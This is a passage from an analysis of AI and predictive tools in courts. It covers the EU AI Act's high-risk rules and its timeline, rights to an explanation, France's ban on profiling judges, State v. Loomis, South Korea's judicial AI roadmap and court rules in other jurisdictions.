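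De Oliveira's claim about correlations also supports his conclusion less than it seems to. A solver can state that Ms Hale filed ten days late without an obstacle, which is a reason specific to her case, but he would still not let it replace the judge because no person wrote the reason. His argument therefore needs a separate defence of human authorship. One possible defence is that parties can hold a judge to her reasons in the next case. Another is that judging takes abilities that programs lack. Paar (2026) argues this for all the core tasks of a judge, though GPT-5's record on the car accident case makes it harder to maintain for rule-following. American practice also poses a difficulty, because if reasons were essential to judicial power, an appeal court would not be exercising that power when it issued a one-line ruling.

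According to a Canadian analysis in Law360, AI-generated decisions must meet the same standard of reason-giving as human decisions, and a person should supervise the key steps.

### Smith, Howard and Edezhath on the parts of a case

A paper by Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath, two of whom work for the government and the appeals court of the District of Columbia, proposes a way to identify which parts of a court's work can use high-performing models without violating due process. It covers every workflow that calls a language model, and extends some points to complex models of any kind. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026).

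This approach suits US law because what due process requires already varies with the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Counting the days to determine whether a claim is late carries little risk of error, and a party can check the result with a calendar. Judging whether an illness made filing "impracticable" carries more risk. A court could therefore allow a program to do the first but not the second, although both affect whether the claimant loses the whole claim.

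### The EU's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The entry for courts in Annex III (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law "to a concrete set of facts".

One example in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* comes close to a predictive system. The tool groups claims with similar facts, searches earlier decisions for similar cases, and uses their outcomes to suggest text for the new decision. The Commission assesses these functions together and classes the tool as high-risk, so a developer cannot avoid that classification by presenting each function as a separate module. A system that only grouped the claims could be exempt.

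Applied to a tribunal that hears claims like Ms Hale's, the Commission's examples work out as follows:

| What the program does | Status |
|---|---|
| Drafts the judgment that rejects her claim | High-risk |
| Reads her facts, picks the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as dismissal | Exempt |
| Sorts claims and recommends which are inadmissible | High-risk |
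| Compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it omits | Exempt |
| Tells visitors to the court's website about deadlines | Outside the class |

The row on admissibility has an exception for "technical checks". Deciding whether an obstacle excused the delay is plainly not such a check. Counting 100 days might be one, but the examples do not settle this.

Another exemption in the Act covers programs that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, if the programs are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The Dutch judge who expected colleagues to explain their deviations from an algorithm envisioned a stronger role for the algorithm. A forecast that a judge sees before deciding would not qualify, because she has not yet completed an assessment.

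The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the guidelines are not binding and that they exclude tools for lawyers from the high-risk class, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. Most commercial programs that forecast rulings for litigants would therefore not count as high-risk.

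Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, document the system, and state how accurate it is. They must also design it so that a person can interpret its output and override it. A recital, which helps interpret the Act but creates no duty of its own, adds that a human must make the final decision. A judge would therefore receive an accuracy figure, such as 80%, that Bex and Prakken say she cannot transfer to the case before her. She could follow the Act's instructions exactly and still apply the figure to that case.

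### When the EU rules apply

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in court were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, systems in use before the new date must comply only if their designs change significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that starts using a predictive system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before these duties apply.

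The Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*) and the consolidated timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* makes no exception for that chapter. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the postponement does not change the duties it does not address. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether a litigant can already rely on the right.

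### Two European rights to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the right of a person who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision that the user of a high-risk system based on the system's output. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a tribunal used a program's draft to reject Ms Hale's claim, a properly reasoned judgment would already contain the main elements, namely the two dates and the absence of an obstacle. The explanation would add only that a program wrote the draft. The right doesn't cover how the program produced its output.

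Data protection law comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The credit agency told her, among other things, that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and the dispute over what else the agency had to tell her reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

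The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The word "actually" excludes a justification composed afterwards, which Volokh's AI judge would be free to give. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The agency need not hand over the algorithm. According to heise's *ECJ*, it may be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result.

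In the late-claim example, Ms Hale would learn from such an explanation that her predicted chance was 70%, that it would have been 30% without a lawyer, and that filing on day 60 instead of day 100 would have made no difference. Any employment lawyer would see from this that the model had ignored the deadline.

The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which limits its use in court. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court read this condition broadly enough to include a score on which someone else "draws strongly", as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. That case was about contracts, so it does not settle whether a judge who draws strongly on a forecast has made an automated decision. EU countries may also restrict data protection rights to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

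Rodrigo Canalli doubts that rights of this kind are enough for judgments. His *Interpretable AI models for judicial decisionmaking* argues that explainability does not meet the requirement that courts publish their decisions and give reasons for them. The credit case supports his argument, because an accurate explanation of how a score was produced can still contain no legal ground for refusing the claim.

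### France's ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of a French law of 23 March 2019 bans anyone from reusing the identity data of judges or registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiling judges in this way could lead parties to choose their court or put pressure on judges.

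The Supreme Court model of Katz and colleagues uses each justice's voting record, so the same model of named French judges would be illegal. A model that reads only the facts of the case remains legal, as does one that relies on whether the claimant has a lawyer. The ban removes one input that is not a legal ground but still allows others. It also disadvantages litigants by stopping researchers from comparing named judges to find out whether one of them treats some group of claimants worse.

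### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on predictions in court concerns reoffending. In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of two offences connected to a drive-by shooting. The judge cited his scores on COMPAS, a commercial set of risk assessment tools, when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to check COMPAS's secret formula and to receive an individual sentence, and that COMPAS should not have considered his sex.

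The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in 2016. The court found it sufficient that outside studies had tested the scores and that Loomis could see his own answers and results. It accepted the use of sex as a factor because men reoffend more often on average. On the individual sentence, it held that a score may be one factor among others but not the determinative one, and it required a written warning to judges about the tool's limitations.

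This requires the judge to have independent reasons, but her judgment is poor evidence that she had them. As in the war crimes experiment, her written reasons could omit what influenced her, and she could list independent factors after a high score had already determined her decision. A court could avoid relying on her account by checking, before it adopts a tool, whether the tool uses the right considerations. The Wisconsin ruling instead leaves it mainly to the judge to correct for doubts about the tool at sentencing.

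### South Korea's roadmap

South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025. Choi and Oh (2026) report in *Governing adjudication with AI* that the roadmap's tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. The judiciary is also building its own language model to assist judges, according to Stanford RegLab's *RegLab hosts South Korean Supreme Court Justice Sook-Yeon Lee* (2026).

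Choi and Oh reviewed Korean research on legal judgment prediction and found separate engineering and legal literatures. No study had both an engineer and a lawyer as authors, and no legal study evaluated a Korean model. They want engineers and lawyers to treat culpability, reason-giving and judicial independence as constraints on a system's design rather than safeguards that a court adds afterwards.

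The difference between a safeguard and a design constraint is easiest to see with culpability, the principle that punishment must be based on the offender's own blame. Suppose a sentencing model has learned that people from a certain neighbourhood receive longer sentences. A safeguard would leave the model unchanged and rely on the judge to notice the pattern. A design constraint would require engineers to remove neighbourhood from the inputs and test whether other inputs, such as school, stand in for it. The roadmap's plan to assess reoffending is also in tension with this principle, because a high risk of future crime does not make someone more to blame for a past one.

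Before any system goes into use, Choi and Oh also want controlled access to court data and simple models that lawyers can interpret. They suggest using SHAP and LIME to show which features mattered, although SHAP scores can be identical for a correct legal rule and a faulty one.

### Guilt, provision and sentence

Their other proposal divides the prediction into the determination of guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence. The triplet common in Chinese systems (article, charge, prison term) has no place for an acquittal, so a model that predicts it has assumed guilt from the start. A Korean drink-driving case shows how much the stages differ:

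| Stage | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Did the defendant drive with this alcohol level? | Evidence, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Provision | Into which range does a level of 0.12 fall? | A threshold in the law |
| Sentence | How large a fine, or how long in prison? | Guidelines and the judge's discretion |

Written rules suit the choice of provision, and accuracy is a meaningful measure there because the answer is right or wrong. But several sentences may be lawful in the same case, so a predicted sentence that differs from the judge's may still be lawful. Predicting the provision and the sentence separately also shows where an error began. L4M's sentencing error, for example, fell when Chen and colleagues supplied the correct provisions.

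Guilt is the stage where prediction is hardest to defend. Where courts convict most defendants, a program that always predicted guilt would be highly accurate but wrong about every innocent person whom the courts acquit. No criminal court may convict a defendant on the ground that most defendants are guilty. Choi and Oh conclude that defining the task is a decision with legal consequences. Separating the stages makes that decision visible, but it does not settle whether anyone should build a predictor for guilt.

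Lee Ho-sun, a law professor at Kookmin University, told The Korea Times that AI could decide summary cases, such as prosecutors' requests for a fine on the documents alone, and free judges for full trials. He also warned that judges who check the program's output at first could come to depend on it.

### Predictive tools and rules in other courts

Many of the predictive tools that courts use or are planning forecast something other than the ruling. A Korean judge named Kwon told Thomson Reuters that the judiciary is working on tools that predict how long a case will take and identify the governing law. The Asia Business Daily's *2024 LegalTech AI Special Show Unveils Legal Blueprint* (2024) describes a planned model that would estimate the chance of a settlement before the first trial date. It would use the complaint, the answer and the parties' preparatory documents, which all predate any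 judgment, so it would avoid much of the outcome leakage that affects academic studies. Singapore's courts offer an online simulator that estimates compensation for traffic accidents from current law and precedents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chatbots, Verdict Prediction, Compensation Claims*. Claimants can use the estimate to negotiate.

China has gone further in criminal cases with Shanghai's "206 System", one of De Oliveira's examples, which helps police, prosecutors and judges check evidence.

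Other court rules restrict judges directly. In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy in July 2025 that forbids district court judges to use AI tools to reach any finding or judgment and holds them fully responsible for the content of their orders. In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has told its judges not to use generative AI to formulate their reasons. Brazil's National Council of Justice decided in 2025 that courts may not use systems whose results a person cannot review. It also barred courts from justifying decisions with tools that score people's character or behaviour to predict crime, which would rule out much of what Wisconsin allowed.

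### Whether any rule requires a program to apply the statute

| Source | Reasons | Human decision | Disclosure about the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg case law on Article 6 | Yes, on points that could decide the case | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No | A person must be able to oversee and override | To the court that uses it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | No | The program's role |
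| EU data protection law | No legal grounds needed | A right to human intervention in many cases | The procedure actually applied |
| French law of 2019 | No | No | No, it bans an input |
| *Loomis* | Grounds independent of the score | Yes | A warning, but not the formula |
| Kerala policy | Yes, from the judge | Yes | Records of use |

None of these rules requires a program to apply the statute, because the duty to apply the law falls on the judge. The Supreme Court of Korea summarises Article 103 of the Korean constitution as requiring judges to rule on the basis of the Constitution and laws and according to their conscience. A model that relied on the shortcut about lawyers could probably meet the AI Act's duties if its developer documented it, reported its 70% accuracy and let the judge override it. But the judgment would be lawful only if the judge looked at the filing date herself.

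The same words can also impose different duties. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares courts in the United States, Britain and Australia with those in China, and finds fundamentally different interpretations of terms such as "transparency" and "fairness". A developer who met a transparency rule in one of these systems would have to check what transparency means in another.

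The law can still regulate a program's content indirectly. If a judge adopts a draft that ignores a decisive time limit, the losing party can appeal on the ground that succeeded in *Ruiz Torija*. Where officials let a program decide, ordinary law can be enough, without any special rule about algorithms. The Robodebt calculation, for example, was unlawful because no statute permitted it. Both remedies depend on someone noticing the error and being able to afford a challenge.
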